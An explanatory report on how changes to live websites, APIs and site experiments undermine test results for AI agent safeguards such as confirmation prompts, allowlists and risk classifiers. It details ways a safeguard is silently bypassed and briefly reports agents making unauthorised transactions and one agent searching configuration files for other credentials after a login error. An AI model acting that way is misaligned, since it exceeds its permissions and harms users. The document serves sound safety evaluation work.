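# How changes in live websites and APIs invalidate tests of AI agent safeguards

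## What does a safeguard test show, and how can a changed service undo it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf, such as ordering groceries, booking a room, sending an email or deleting files. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning they are impossible or very hard to undo. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are checks that block an action or require a person's approval before it can cause serious or lasting harm. They test a safeguard before release and record how often it fails. But the agent then operates on websites and services that other companies run and keep changing. After such a change, the recorded failure rate may no longer be accurate.

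OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how an early browser agent performed without a safeguard. On 100 prompts of the kind OpenAI expected from users, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. Having the agent ask for confirmation before such steps cut the risk by about 90%.

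### What an agent acts through

An agent reaches a service through an interface, which may be a web page, an API or a tool definition. On a web page, the agent clicks and types as a person would. An API (application programming interface) accepts structured requests directly from software. A tool packages an operation for a language model, and its tool definition gives the model the tool's name, description and schema. Many services now offer tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), lets the language model find and call tools on its own, and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

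*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for web agents, lists the HTML source, the accessibility tree, a screenshot and the URL as things an agent can read from a web page. HTML describes the page's elements as a tree. The accessibility tree is a simpler version that browsers also supply to screen readers, with a role and a label for each element ("button", "Place order"). A screenshot holds only pixels. These views can differ. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well web agents obey policies, includes 40 tasks whose key signal appears only in the pixels, for example as an icon or a colour, and 40 more whose key signal appears only in the HTML and its accessibility attributes. A safeguard that reads only one of these views cannot notice a change that a company makes only in another.

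APIs and tools have a schema in place of a page. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a call may contain and their allowed values. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples* shows a very small schema for a tool called "delete-user", which takes one text field, the user's ID, and carries a hint that it is destructive. Schemas often include defaults, the values a service uses when a call leaves fields out. Ratovksy's *Unlocking the Spec* gives the example of an API that returns search results in pages. Callers may set the number of entries per page, and those who don't get the provider's number. According to the documentation of the schema library json-everything, defaults play no part in validation, the step that checks a call against the schema. Every old call therefore still passes validation after a provider changes a default.

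### The usual safeguards

The most familiar safeguard is the confirmation prompt. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent in Google's browser that tries to pause for the user's permission before it completes a purchase or sends a message. The agent also uses a kind of blocklist. It checks each destination against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks before visiting a site on the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an allowlist, which is a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything and that run without further checks.

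Tool policies attach a rule to each tool. The official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) suggests that an application might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, and ask the user about one the server marks as destructive. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) applies simple rules to every proposed call and passes it, blocks it or sends back a correction. A spending limit caps the amount an agent can pay. A cap enforced by the card issuer holds whatever the shop's page looks like, but one enforced by a program that reads the price off the page depends on that page.

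Model-based risk classifiers are more flexible. The one in *OSGuard* (2026) reads the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. Chrome's agent has a separate critic model that receives only metadata about the action, not raw web content. This protects the critic from malicious text on a page. A redesign can't confuse the critic directly either, but the critic is unlikely to detect that a familiar button now does something new.

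### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers summarise a test of any of these safeguards. The miss rate is the share of actions needing a block or a confirmation that the safeguard lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Many papers report recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Zheng and colleagues point out that a safeguard with 95% recall still lets through one risky action in twenty.

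Developers usually have to trade missed dangerous actions against false alarms. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The false-alarm rate was measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but the miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives the miss rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

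People stop reading confirmation prompts when nearly all of them are false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A confirmation prompt's miss rate measures how often the agent failed to ask, not whether the user was paying attention, so a service change that sets off many needless prompts can weaken the safeguard without changing its miss rate.

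False alarms often come from ordinary actions that look like dangerous ones. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each step of an agent's work, and its error analysis covers 307 false alarms and 268 misses. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false alarms, while the misses had more varied causes.

Both rates depend on the test conditions, including the choice of cases and the set-up around the model. Anthropic reports a 7% miss rate against deliberately devised attacks and warns readers not to take it as the rate on real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% on a set of deliberately difficult workplace tasks, and at a rate of 7.4% when given written instructions on when to ask the user. The scoring can also be inaccurate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System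 Card* (2025) gives a confirmation recall of 91.0% and adds that flaws in the test make this an underestimate.

The interface is another test condition, and the one the developer doesn't control. Zheng and colleagues come closest to showing its effect on a safeguard. They trained a classifier on labelled actions from 115 websites. It missed 16.8% of high-risk actions when tested on new actions from those sites, 9.8% on unfamiliar sites from familiar categories, and 33.2% on sites from two categories absent from training (social media and entertainment). The lower miss rate on unfamiliar sites from familiar categories shows that novelty alone doesn't make a safeguard worse. The classifier is a small model from 2025, and its miss rates are out of date. The study also compares different sites, while the concern here is one site changing over time. It does show that an unchanged safeguard can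 have a miss rate twice as high on one set of pages as on another.

### Four ways a change can undo a result

Suppose a shopping agent makes 1,000 purchases a month and must ask its user before it clicks "Place order". Its developer tested this safeguard on a snapshot, a fixed copy of the shop's website, and found a miss rate of 1%, so about 10 purchases a month go through without the agent asking. The shop can make the 1% figure wrong in four ways, none of which requires bad intent.

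A change to a site can stop a safeguard from triggering. If the safeguard looks for the words "Place order" and the shop renames its button "Buy now", the rule matches nothing and the agent clicks. Rules of this kind are common. The policies that *ST-WebAgentBench* uses to score an agent's behaviour in a test include lists of forbidden URLs and checks for particular page elements. Classifiers can also rely on wording. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk because of its label, although clicking it did not necessarily submit an order. That was a false alarm, but a model that relies on labels in this way could well miss a final button with a mild label such as "Continue".

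An action may come to have a different effect. For example, a "Checkout" button that used to open a summary page may now charge the stored card, but the safeguard still allows the click because the button looks the same. An API provider can cause the same problem by changing a default, so that a deletion that used to be recoverable for 30 days becomes permanent immediately. Such changes also make the test's answer key wrong. If the developer marked "Checkout" as harmless, a rerun of the old test would count allowing the payment as a correct decision.

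A new route may bypass the check. For example, the shop might keep its old checkout but add a one-click purchase button to every product page, or a server might add a second tool that can place orders. Under the November 2025 MCP specification, a server declares whether it will announce changes to its list of tools, so an application can't count on being notified (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic has dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code. Many users had set broad rules that approved any Python command, which would have let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Claude Code now drops such rules when its automatic mode starts, but Anthropic expects its list of rules to drop to remain incomplete.

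Finally, the old test may no longer reach the dangerous step. If the shop adds a login window before the payment page, the test agent may get stuck there and never place an order. A program that counts only unconfirmed orders will then record zero misses. Levy and colleagues saw a similar effect from a different cause. One of their agents, WebVoyager, finished 12.8% of its tasks, and 10.3% without breaking a policy. They attribute the small gap, which could be mistaken for good conduct, to the agent seldom getting far enough for the policies to apply. Testers can avoid this error by reporting how many runs reached the step where the safeguard should act and computing the miss rate from those runs alone.

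Levy and colleagues call the underlying problem "application drift", meaning a change in the interface or business logic after an agent's training. They say a credible benchmark must cover it. They ran their own experiments on hosted copies of three applications.

### Errors and silent changes

Some changes produce an error, as when an API rejects a call that lacks a newly required field, or a locator, the expression a program uses to find an element on a page, finds nothing. These errors are useful. In *GuardianAgentBench*, the system returns a call without a required user ID to the agent with a message naming the missing field. After a set number of failed retries, it blocks the call and alerts a person.

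A silent change produces no error or notice, so the agent and its safeguard keep running as before. If a service renames a button, a rule that checks for the old name stops matching, which looks the same as when there is nothing to catch. Changing an action's consequence or adding another route is also silent, because the action still succeeds and the old route still works.

An agent can also hide a change that would otherwise cause a visible error. A conventional script stops when its button disappears, but an agent tends to look for another way to finish the job, which is much of its appeal. If "Place order" vanishes from the shop, an agent may find "Buy now" instead, and the user will never learn that anything broke. In a more extreme case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

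### The checkout example in numbers

Now let the shop redesign its site so that 20% of purchases go through a one-click button. The safeguard still works on the old checkout, but it misses 60% of purchases through the new button. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Purchases a month | Miss rate | Purchases without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| After: "Place order" | 800 | 1% | 8 |
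| After: one-click button | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| After: both routes | 1,000 | 12.8% | 128 |

The new overall rate is an average of the two routes, weighted by how many purchases take each:

miss rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*₁ + *s* × *m*₂ = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%

Here *s* is the share of purchases made through the new button, *m*₁ is the miss rate on the old route, and *m*₂ is the miss rate on the new one. The old test report still shows a miss rate of 1%. Rerunning the test on the snapshot would give 1% again, as would rerunning it on the live site using only the old checkout.

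The safeguard works so badly on the one-click button that misses would double from 10 to 20 if only 17 of the 1,000 purchases went through it. Improving the safeguard on the old checkout would hardly help, since even a perfect one there would still leave 120 purchases without a question.

A developer who has noticed the new button but hasn't yet tested it can also use the formula to put limits on the overall miss rate. The developer knows *s* from the agent's logs, and *m*₂ must be between 0% and 100%. If the old route still performs as it did, the overall miss rate is between 0.8% and 20.8%, or 8 to 208 purchases a month, and only a test of the new button can narrow that range.

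## How quickly do websites change enough to invalidate a test?

Websites change often, but most changes are new headlines, prices or advertisements, which don't affect how a safeguard works. Estimates of how long a test result stays accurate therefore depend on which changes one counts.

A website can change in content, structure or workflow. Content is the information on a page, such as text, pictures and prices. Structure is the arrangement of the elements that hold the content, along with the HTML attributes that identify them. Workflow is the steps that lead to a result and what each step does. For example, an online shop changes its workflow when it removes the order summary page and charges the card one click earlier.

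Changes to a website's content rarely affect a safeguard unless it reads the content that changed, such as a button's wording or a price it compares with a spending limit. Changes to structure mainly affect surface-level rules, which match visible details such as a URL, a button's text or a page element. Changes to workflow can affect any safeguard, because the dangerous step may move to a place where nothing checks for it. Researchers have measured content changes most and workflow changes least, so the most precise figures are for the changes least likely to affect a safeguard.

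### What web crawls have measured

The largest measurements come from search-engine research, because a search engine has to update its copy of a page when the page changes. In an early study published in 2000, Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded 720,000 pages from 270 popular web servers every day for four months. They counted a page as changed if anything in its file differed, including the HTML. Half of the pages had changed after about 50 days. This took 11 days for pages on .com addresses and the full four months for pages on .gov addresses. *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues, 2004) later extended this work.

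Fetterly and colleagues fetched 151 million pages once a week for 11 weeks in the winter of 2002–03. From one week to the next, 65.2% of pages stayed exactly the same, and another 9.2% apparently changed only in their HTML markup. Most of the remaining changes were small, and only about 3% of pages changed largely or completely in a week.

The amount of changed text is a poor guide to the effect on a safeguard, as the method of this crawl shows. Fetterly and colleagues cut each page's text into overlapping runs of five words. They defined the similarity of two versions as the number of runs found in both, divided by the number of different runs found in either. Suppose a shop renames "Place order" to "Buy now" on a page of 1,000 words. Six of the 1,000 runs change:

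similarity = (1,000 − 6) / (1,000 + 6) = 98.8%

To save space, the researchers kept only 84 sampled runs of text for each page, and each sample matches with a probability equal to the similarity. At a similarity of 0.988, the chance that all 84 match is 0.988⁸⁴, or about 36%. In those cases, the crawl would have recorded no change in the text, even though a rule that looks for "Place order" would have stopped working. The crawl would also have counted a front page full of new headlines as a large change, even though new headlines don't affect a purchase.

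Ntoulas, Cho and Olston (2004), in *What's New on the Web?*, followed whole sites for longer, downloading up to 200,000 pages from each of 154 popular sites every week for 51 weeks. Of the pages that lasted throughout, about half never changed and about 15% changed every week. But after nine months, new pages had replaced half of the original ones. The researchers counted a page that moved to a new URL as a new page, which is the right way to count for a safeguard with a list of forbidden URLs, because a payment page that moves is no longer on the list.

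Links changed fastest, and only 24% of the original ones remained after a year. Because links are the routes through a site, their turnover is the crawls' closest measure of changes in workflow. It is a rough measure, because a link to an old news story counted as much as the link to a shopping basket.

An average rate from these studies can't be assumed to apply to a particular shop. Ntoulas and colleagues found that half of the pages that lasted the year didn't change in that time. If every page had the same 65.2% chance of staying unchanged each week, almost none would have gone a year without a change. The two samples differ, but both teams found that how much a page has changed in the past helps predict how much it will change next. A developer therefore learns more from the history of the sites an agent uses than from a figure for the whole web. Averages can also reflect pages that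 no agent would visit. In the crawl by Fetterly and colleagues, German pages seemed to change unusually fast, but the team traced much of the effect to machine-generated pornographic spam. A single machine served more than 15% of the .de addresses in their sample.

Small changes can also add up. Ntoulas and colleagues found that pages that changed 30 to 40 times in the year typically changed by only 5–10% each time, but by more than 50% overall. Pages that changed every week differed by about 17% each time but by only about 30% overall, because the same part of the page, such as a weather report or an advertisement, kept changing. A developer who compares a page only with last week's version could miss how much it has changed since the snapshot on which the safeguard passed its test.

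Both crawls are more than 20 years old, and they largely missed the pages where irreversible actions happen. Fetterly and colleagues left out pages served over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that shops use for payments. A crawler that only follows links also doesn't log in, fill a basket or submit an order.

### How long page-extraction rules survive

Better evidence on structure comes from people who extract data from websites, for example to track competitors' prices. Their programs rely on locators, which stop working when the structure around their targets changes too much. *Robust web extraction* (2009) explains that this happens repeatedly because many sites generate their pages with scripts, so the pages share a structure that changes when the company edits the script. One edit can therefore break a locator or a surface-level rule on every product page at once, so passing a test on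 50 product pages of one shop is much weaker evidence than passing on 50 separately built sites.

How long a locator lasts depends on how its author wrote it. An absolute locator gives the target's position counted from the top of the page, such as the first link in the fourth block, so a new banner can break it. A relative locator starts from something recognisable near the target. *Robust Web Content Extraction*, a 2006 study from Poznan University of Economics, compared the two kinds using 4,000 queries on several hundred pages and found the relative ones significantly more robust.

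In *Robust and Noise Resistant Wrapper Induction*, Furche, Guo and colleagues (2016) tested a program that writes locators automatically, and measured how long the locators survived over a much longer period. They used six years of Internet Archive copies, at 20-day intervals, of more than 100 popular pages from over 50 sites. One locator finds a film's director on the film database IMDb by looking for a block that begins with "Director:" and then for an element inside it that an HTML attribute marks as a name. The program's locators often kept working for hundreds of days and sometimes for thousands, although their targets moved many times. They lasted at least as long as locators written by people.

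So a page's structure can change often without breaking a well-written rule. But a surface-level safeguard probably won't last as long as these locators did. The locators depend on informative labels and attributes, which popular sites may offer more of than most sites do. *WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of data extraction by web agents, reports that most websites lack such semantic markup, and that many obscure their HTML or use identifiers that keep changing.

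Safeguarding is also harder than extraction because a safeguard has to catch every element that can place an order, including elements the shop adds later, whereas an extraction rule only has to find one known item. A locator for the "Place order" button could keep working for a thousand days while the safeguard misses a new one-click button next to it.

### How quickly agent tasks expire

Benchmarks for web agents come closer to measuring workflow because each task covers a whole activity, such as finding a flight or filtering a list of products. When a site changes too much, the task becomes impossible or the recorded steps for completing it stop working.

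The best-known figure comes from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which checked whether 650 randomly chosen tasks from the 2023 benchmark Mind2Web were still usable. Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks on recorded copies of 137 websites, according to Bohra and colleagues. Of the 650 tasks, 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference path, the recorded series of steps that leads to the goal. A sample of this size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 51%.

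The original benchmark appeared in June 2023 and the check in April 2025, 22 months later, though the true interval between recording and checking may differ by some months. If tasks expired at a constant rate over the 22 months, about 3% of the remaining ones expired each month, and a set of 100 tasks would lose about eight in its first three months. This rate is a rough average, because a single redesign can invalidate all the tasks on a site at once.

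The 47% also combines different kinds of change. Xue and colleagues called a task invalid if the site's structure had changed, if the site had removed a feature the task needed, or if the task itself was out of date. An outdated reference path is the most interesting case for safeguards, because the task may still be possible by a route no one has tested. The researchers don't give a separate figure for this case.

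Some tasks expire even if the website stays the same. The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75 of them contain a fixed date, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Once the date has passed, an agent can't complete the booking search.

Other tasks can still be completed, but their correct answer changes. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent entered in a competition based on the WebRetriever benchmark, in which agents look up facts on live websites. Han found that 13 of the 100 public tasks had a reference answer that no longer matched the site or that used a different definition. In one case, the reference answer and the site measured global warming potential over different periods, one over 100 years and the other over 20. WebRetriever came out in July 2026, and Han's agent made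 its official runs in late August and early September, so some answers may have expired within weeks. But the 13% can't be converted into a monthly rate, because a mismatch in definitions may have existed from the start and the reference answers must have been recorded some time before July.

These 13 tasks mainly concern content. An agent that navigates the site correctly and reads the current figure would fail the test, but a safeguard on that site should behave as before. Another 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network, perhaps for reasons unrelated to any change in the sites.

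Benchmark designers can handle changing content by refreshing the answers. *WebLists* has 200 tasks on 50 websites, and a script collects the current correct data from each site just before the agent runs. The answers can therefore stay current as sites add job postings or blog articles, without manual relabelling. But the script depends on each site's structure, so a redesign could break it.

### Dropped and rewritten tasks

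Evaluators have handled WebVoyager's expired tasks differently, according to a comparison of published evaluations by Akkil and colleagues. The developers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. Skyvern's developers removed eight and made others easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars when the task had asked for five. OpenAI removed an unknown number when it tested its Operator agent.

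These decisions affect the results. The last column below gives the range of scores an agent could have reached on all 643 tasks, from failing all the dropped tasks to completing all of them.

| Agent | Tasks scored | Reported success | Possible success on all 643 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E (with self-checking) | 643 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81.4–89.9% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7–86.0% |
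| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6–82.1% |
| Operator | unknown | 87% | unknown |

Browser Use's reported lead over Agent-E is almost eight percentage points, but it could be as small as 0.2 points if Browser Use would have failed all the tasks its developers dropped. The ranges don't include the effect of rewritten tasks or different scoring methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Even a new date can change a task's difficulty. If an agent has to click through a calendar month by month, booking a stay eight months away takes more steps than booking one next week. Akkil and colleagues solved this by having a script fill in dates at a fixed distance from the day of the test. They also rewrote ambiguous tasks and replaced many easy ones. On their version, Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported. That gap doesn't measure the effect of dropping expired tasks,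 because the new set was also harder. Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing tasks that become impossible and recalculating every earlier score.

Dropping expired cases is riskier in a safeguard test than in a ranking of agents. Expired cases tend to come from sites that have changed, where the safeguard most needs a new test. Dropping them leaves mostly cases from sites that have stayed the same.

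Suppose that 47 of a developer's 100 safeguard tests expire, as in the Mind2Web sample, and the other 53 still show a miss rate of 1%. If the expired tests represent 47% of the agent's work, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 47.5%. A developer who deletes the 47 and reports 1% assumes the safeguard works as well on the changed sites as on the unchanged ones.

### When a task and its safeguard expire separately

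None of these benchmark studies tested a safeguard. They measured whether a task was still usable or whether an agent could complete it, and a task can expire while the safeguard on the same site works perfectly. The opposite can happen too. The shop from the previous section could produce any of the following results, if its safeguard looks for a button that says "Place order":

| Change to the shop | Test task | Safeguard |
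|---|---|---|
| The product in the test sells out | fails | still works |
| The shop raises its prices | succeeds | still works |
| A login window blocks the checkout | fails | gets no test |
| "Place order" becomes "Buy now" | succeeds if the agent adapts | never asks |
| A one-click button appears | succeeds in fewer steps | doesn't ask on that route |

The cases in the last two rows are dangerous because a count of expired tasks is likely to miss them. The agent reaches its goal, the test program marks the task as a success, and nobody has a reason to look at the run. The 47% figure therefore isn't an upper limit on how many safeguards have stopped working. It isn't a lower limit either, because many of the expired tasks may have failed for reasons like a product selling out.

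Task expiry may also become a weaker warning as agents improve. When an agent can work around a missing button, its developer is more likely to see a steady success rate after a redesign, even if the redesign broke the safeguard.

Some automatic scoring programs are a closer comparison because they rely on the same details as surface-level rules. Mind2Web-Live, an offshoot of Mind2Web for live sites, checks whether an agent passes certain "key nodes", such as a particular URL or page element. Xue and colleagues regard this method as less reliable because websites change. If a URL moves, the program can miss a step the agent took, just as a safeguard can miss a payment page. The rate of these misses would be a useful estimate of how quickly surface-level rules expire, but Xue and colleagues don't report it.

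Han suggests that benchmark maintainers store a dated screenshot of the evidence with each reference answer. Safeguard testers could save a dated screenshot of the step where the safeguard should act, along with the page's HTML and a record of what the click did. If a test on a shopping site later fails, they can then tell whether the shop changed its checkout or ran out of the product.

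## What is being tested when visitors see different versions of one site?

A large website usually serves many versions at once. A developer can test a safeguard on the live site, find that it works, and still not know whether it works on the versions other users see.

Companies create some of these versions deliberately. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page, called variants, to randomly chosen groups of visitors and compares how the groups behave. In a gradual release, it gives a new feature to perhaps 1% of visitors at first and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. Personalization adapts a page to what the company knows about a visitor, such as past purchases. Pages also differ by region, language, device and whether the visitor has logged in.

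Any of these differences can affect a safeguard. A rule that looks for the text "Place order" will miss a German button labeled "Jetzt kaufen". If a safeguard with a 100-dollar limit reads only the number in a price, it will allow a payment of 100 pounds. And if a shop offers one-click purchases only to customers with a saved card, a test without an account won't cover the one-click button.

### How a site assigns visitors to variants

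Companies want returning visitors to see the same variant each time. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes how the shopping app Wish does this. Wish's software joins the experiment's ID to the user's ID and applies a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software uses the result to derive two numbers between 0 and 99. The first determines whether the user takes part in the experiment, and the second determines which variant a participant sees.

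Suppose a shop uses this method to test a one-click purchase button. It includes users whose first number is below 10 and shows the button to those among them whose second number is 50 or above. The button appears for half of 10%, or 5% of users. While these thresholds stay the same, an account in the other 95% won't see the button however often it returns, because its numbers don't change during the experiment. If the shop later raises the first threshold from 10 to 40, the original participants keep their variant and new ones join them. A test account may therefore get the button weeks after the agent's safeguard passed its test.

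The hashed text includes the experiment's ID so that a user's variant in one experiment doesn't affect their variant in another. Li and colleagues found that under Wish's earlier method, users who saw the unchanged page in one experiment were more likely to see it in others. On a site with this fault, a set of test accounts would cover fewer combinations of variants than its size suggests.

A site can assign variants to visitors without an account by using a cookie, a small file that it stores in the browser. Deleting the cookie may then change which variant the visitor sees, but it makes no difference on a site that assigns variants by account.

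### How many experiments run at once

In slides about Microsoft's experiments, Dmitriev (2016) wrote that 300 to 500 were running on the search engine Bing at any time, and that each user was in at least 30 of them. With two variants per experiment, that allows 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, and Dmitriev concluded that "there is no single Bing". Microsoft also kept 10% of eligible users out of all experiments and changed this group only once a year, so a developer with a single test account had a one-in-ten chance of seeing no experimental variant for months.

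Microsoft now runs thousands of A/B tests a month across most of its major products. According to *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026), companies such as Google, Amazon and Netflix run thousands a year, and some organizations have tens of thousands running at once.

Many of these experiments don't matter to a safeguard. *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of the research, gives a new font colour for results and a new position for advertisements as typical examples for search engines. But companies also experiment on the pages where people spend money. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) collects 318 past website experiments, 94 of them from retail, and its categories include checkout, forms, navigation and price comparisons. The new variant won in 137 of them, or 43%. If companies usually drop variants that don't win, a developer who tests on an experimental page will often be testing a page that the company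 will soon remove.

### What audits with matched accounts found

Two visitors may see different pages even when the site is serving them the same variant, because a product sold out between their visits or they reached data centres with slightly different data. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) controlled for this by adding a second visitor with exactly the same settings to each experiment. Differences between the two matching visitors measured the noise, and the study counted only differences beyond that level as personalization.

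"Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites" examined ten general retailers and six travel sites. The researchers recruited 300 people to run 20 searches on each of several sites. Whenever a person searched, the researchers' server sent the site the same search twice, at the same time and from the same address but without cookies. The study found evidence of personalization on nine of the 16 sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some prices differed by hundreds of dollars.

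The researchers then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Logging in to the travel site Cheaptickets changed the price of about 5% of hotels, by an average of $12. Home Depot's site structured its HTML differently for desktop browsers, iPhones and Android phones, so a rule that finds a button by its place in the desktop page may find nothing on the phone version.

On Expedia, the twins' results never matched. The site was running an A/B test that sorted visitors into three groups by their cookies. A test browser that deleted its cookies after every search landed in the first group 62% of the time, the second 21% and the third 9%. The other results matched no known group. Browsers that kept their cookies stayed in the same group for about three weeks, until Expedia reshuffled the groups. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive tests on its users.

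These findings date from spring 2014 and cover search results and prices, not checkouts. They show that one site can have several lasting versions, but they don't measure how often a safeguard would fail on one of them.

*Same Cart Different Price* (2025), Groundwork Collaborative's audit of the grocery service Instacart, found a similar pattern. Volunteers added the same items from the same store to their baskets at the same time. Across five tests, 74% of items had more than one price. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers fell into one of seven price groups. About a quarter saw the lowest total, $81.24, while 5% saw the highest, $86.78. If an agent had to ask its user before spending more than $85, a developer testing with an account in the cheapest group would never have seen the limit take effect.

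The auditors could not explain the prices by age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. The company said it assigned customers to price tests at random. A developer therefore couldn't have chosen a test account that was sure to get the highest price. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

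### Sites that respond differently to agents

A test agent may also see a page that no person sees. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that a site can recognize agents and send them different content, because agents tend to have more uniform browser settings than people and may fill in forms instantly.

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, measured how sites responded to automated visitors that identified themselves. They requested the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs, a simple one that only downloads pages and a headless browser, which is a full browser without a visible window. Neither program could read the page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, though there were only 35 of the latter. The two programs also got different treatment: 25 sites sent the page to the simple program but refused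 the browser, and ten did the reverse.

The researchers also examined four large merchants in detail. Three blocked the programs from their offer pages but let in an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser with the person present. A safeguard test run through a headless browser might therefore never reach a checkout that the same agent would reach on a user's computer. The comparison doesn't prove that the sites blocked the programs for declaring themselves automated, because the two set-ups differed in other ways and the census included no undeclared visitor.

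Part of this variation comes from bot defences, services that decide whether to admit a visitor, set a puzzle or block the visit. Some never show a puzzle. They score the visitor's browser, account and behaviour, and the site may require an extra login step if the score is low. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) looked for four major defences on 350,174 landing pages and found at least one on 35,786, or about 10%. The true share of sites is higher because companies often put the defences only on login or checkout pages. The most common of the four, which shows no puzzle, accounted for 67% of the cases.

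Defence providers score a visitor only during a real session, so a snapshot of a site cannot contain that score. For this reason, Ousat and colleagues tested agents against live defences. In their experiments, the same agent on the same task could pass or fail depending on the browser and account it used. A saved copy of a checkout may therefore lack a login step that some users' agents will meet, and a test on that copy can't show how the safeguard behaves at that step.

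### How many test accounts are enough

A developer who can't see a site's experiments can still calculate the chance of meeting a variant. If a site assigns accounts at random and a share *p* of them see the variant, the chance that at least one of *n* independent test accounts sees it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the one-click button that 5% of accounts see, 59 accounts give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%.

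| Share of accounts that see the variant | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 9% (Expedia's smallest known group) | 32 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the site always shows an account the same version, one account has a 5% chance of seeing the button whether it visits once or 59 times. Using 59 accounts may not be enough either if they all share the same region, device and lack of purchase history, because a shop may limit an experiment to returning customers or to another country.

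Repeated visits help once the developer has found an account with the button. Suppose, as before, that the safeguard misses 60% of one-click purchases. A single test purchase has a 40% chance of revealing no miss, but four purchases from that account have a 97% chance of revealing at least one.

Persistent assignment also concentrates the harm on a few users. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 monthly purchases go through the one-click button, where the miss rate is 60%, and the rest go through the old checkout, where it is still 1%. The overall miss rate is then 3.95%, so about 40 purchases a month go through without the user being asked. Of these, 30 belong to the 5% of users who have the button, and their miss rate stays at 60% for as long as the experiment runs.

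Ten independent experiments with two variants each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of a site. If every experiment divides users equally, a developer would need about 3,070 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing one particular combination. But few failures should depend on all ten experiments at once. Nine accounts give a 95% chance of seeing both variants of every experiment. Some failures need two changes together, such as a renamed button on a site that has also dropped its order summary. Twenty-nine accounts give a 95% chance of seeing every pair of variants from different experiments. These numbers rise steeply if some variants are rare.

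### What to fix and what to record

An evaluator can hold many conditions constant. Hannak and colleagues ran matched searches at the same moment from one block of internet addresses in Boston, with identical browser settings except for any setting they were testing. A safeguard tester could also fix the account, the cookies and, with the site operator's help, the experiment flags (the settings that turn a variant on or off). With these controls, a different result on a later rerun is less likely to come from a different variant.

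The drawback is that the test covers only one version of the site. By keeping every search in Boston, Hannak and colleagues left out regional differences, although *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) had already found prices that varied by location. They note that their method can find personalization but can't show that a site has none. Accounts run by researchers also tend to behave in simple, predictable ways. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tries to reduce this weakness by having AI agents act out detailed and varied personas.

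Evaluators can at least record the conditions they don't hold constant. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues list the time, language and region settings, currency, delivery destination, login state and type of agent, and they added the network location after their first trials. In a separate check of 330 online shops, they looked for New York delivery terms while working from Canada. Thirty shops showed prices in Canadian dollars or pounds to the simple program, but only ten did so to the headless browser. A tester who had recorded only the shop's name and the date couldn't have explained the difference.

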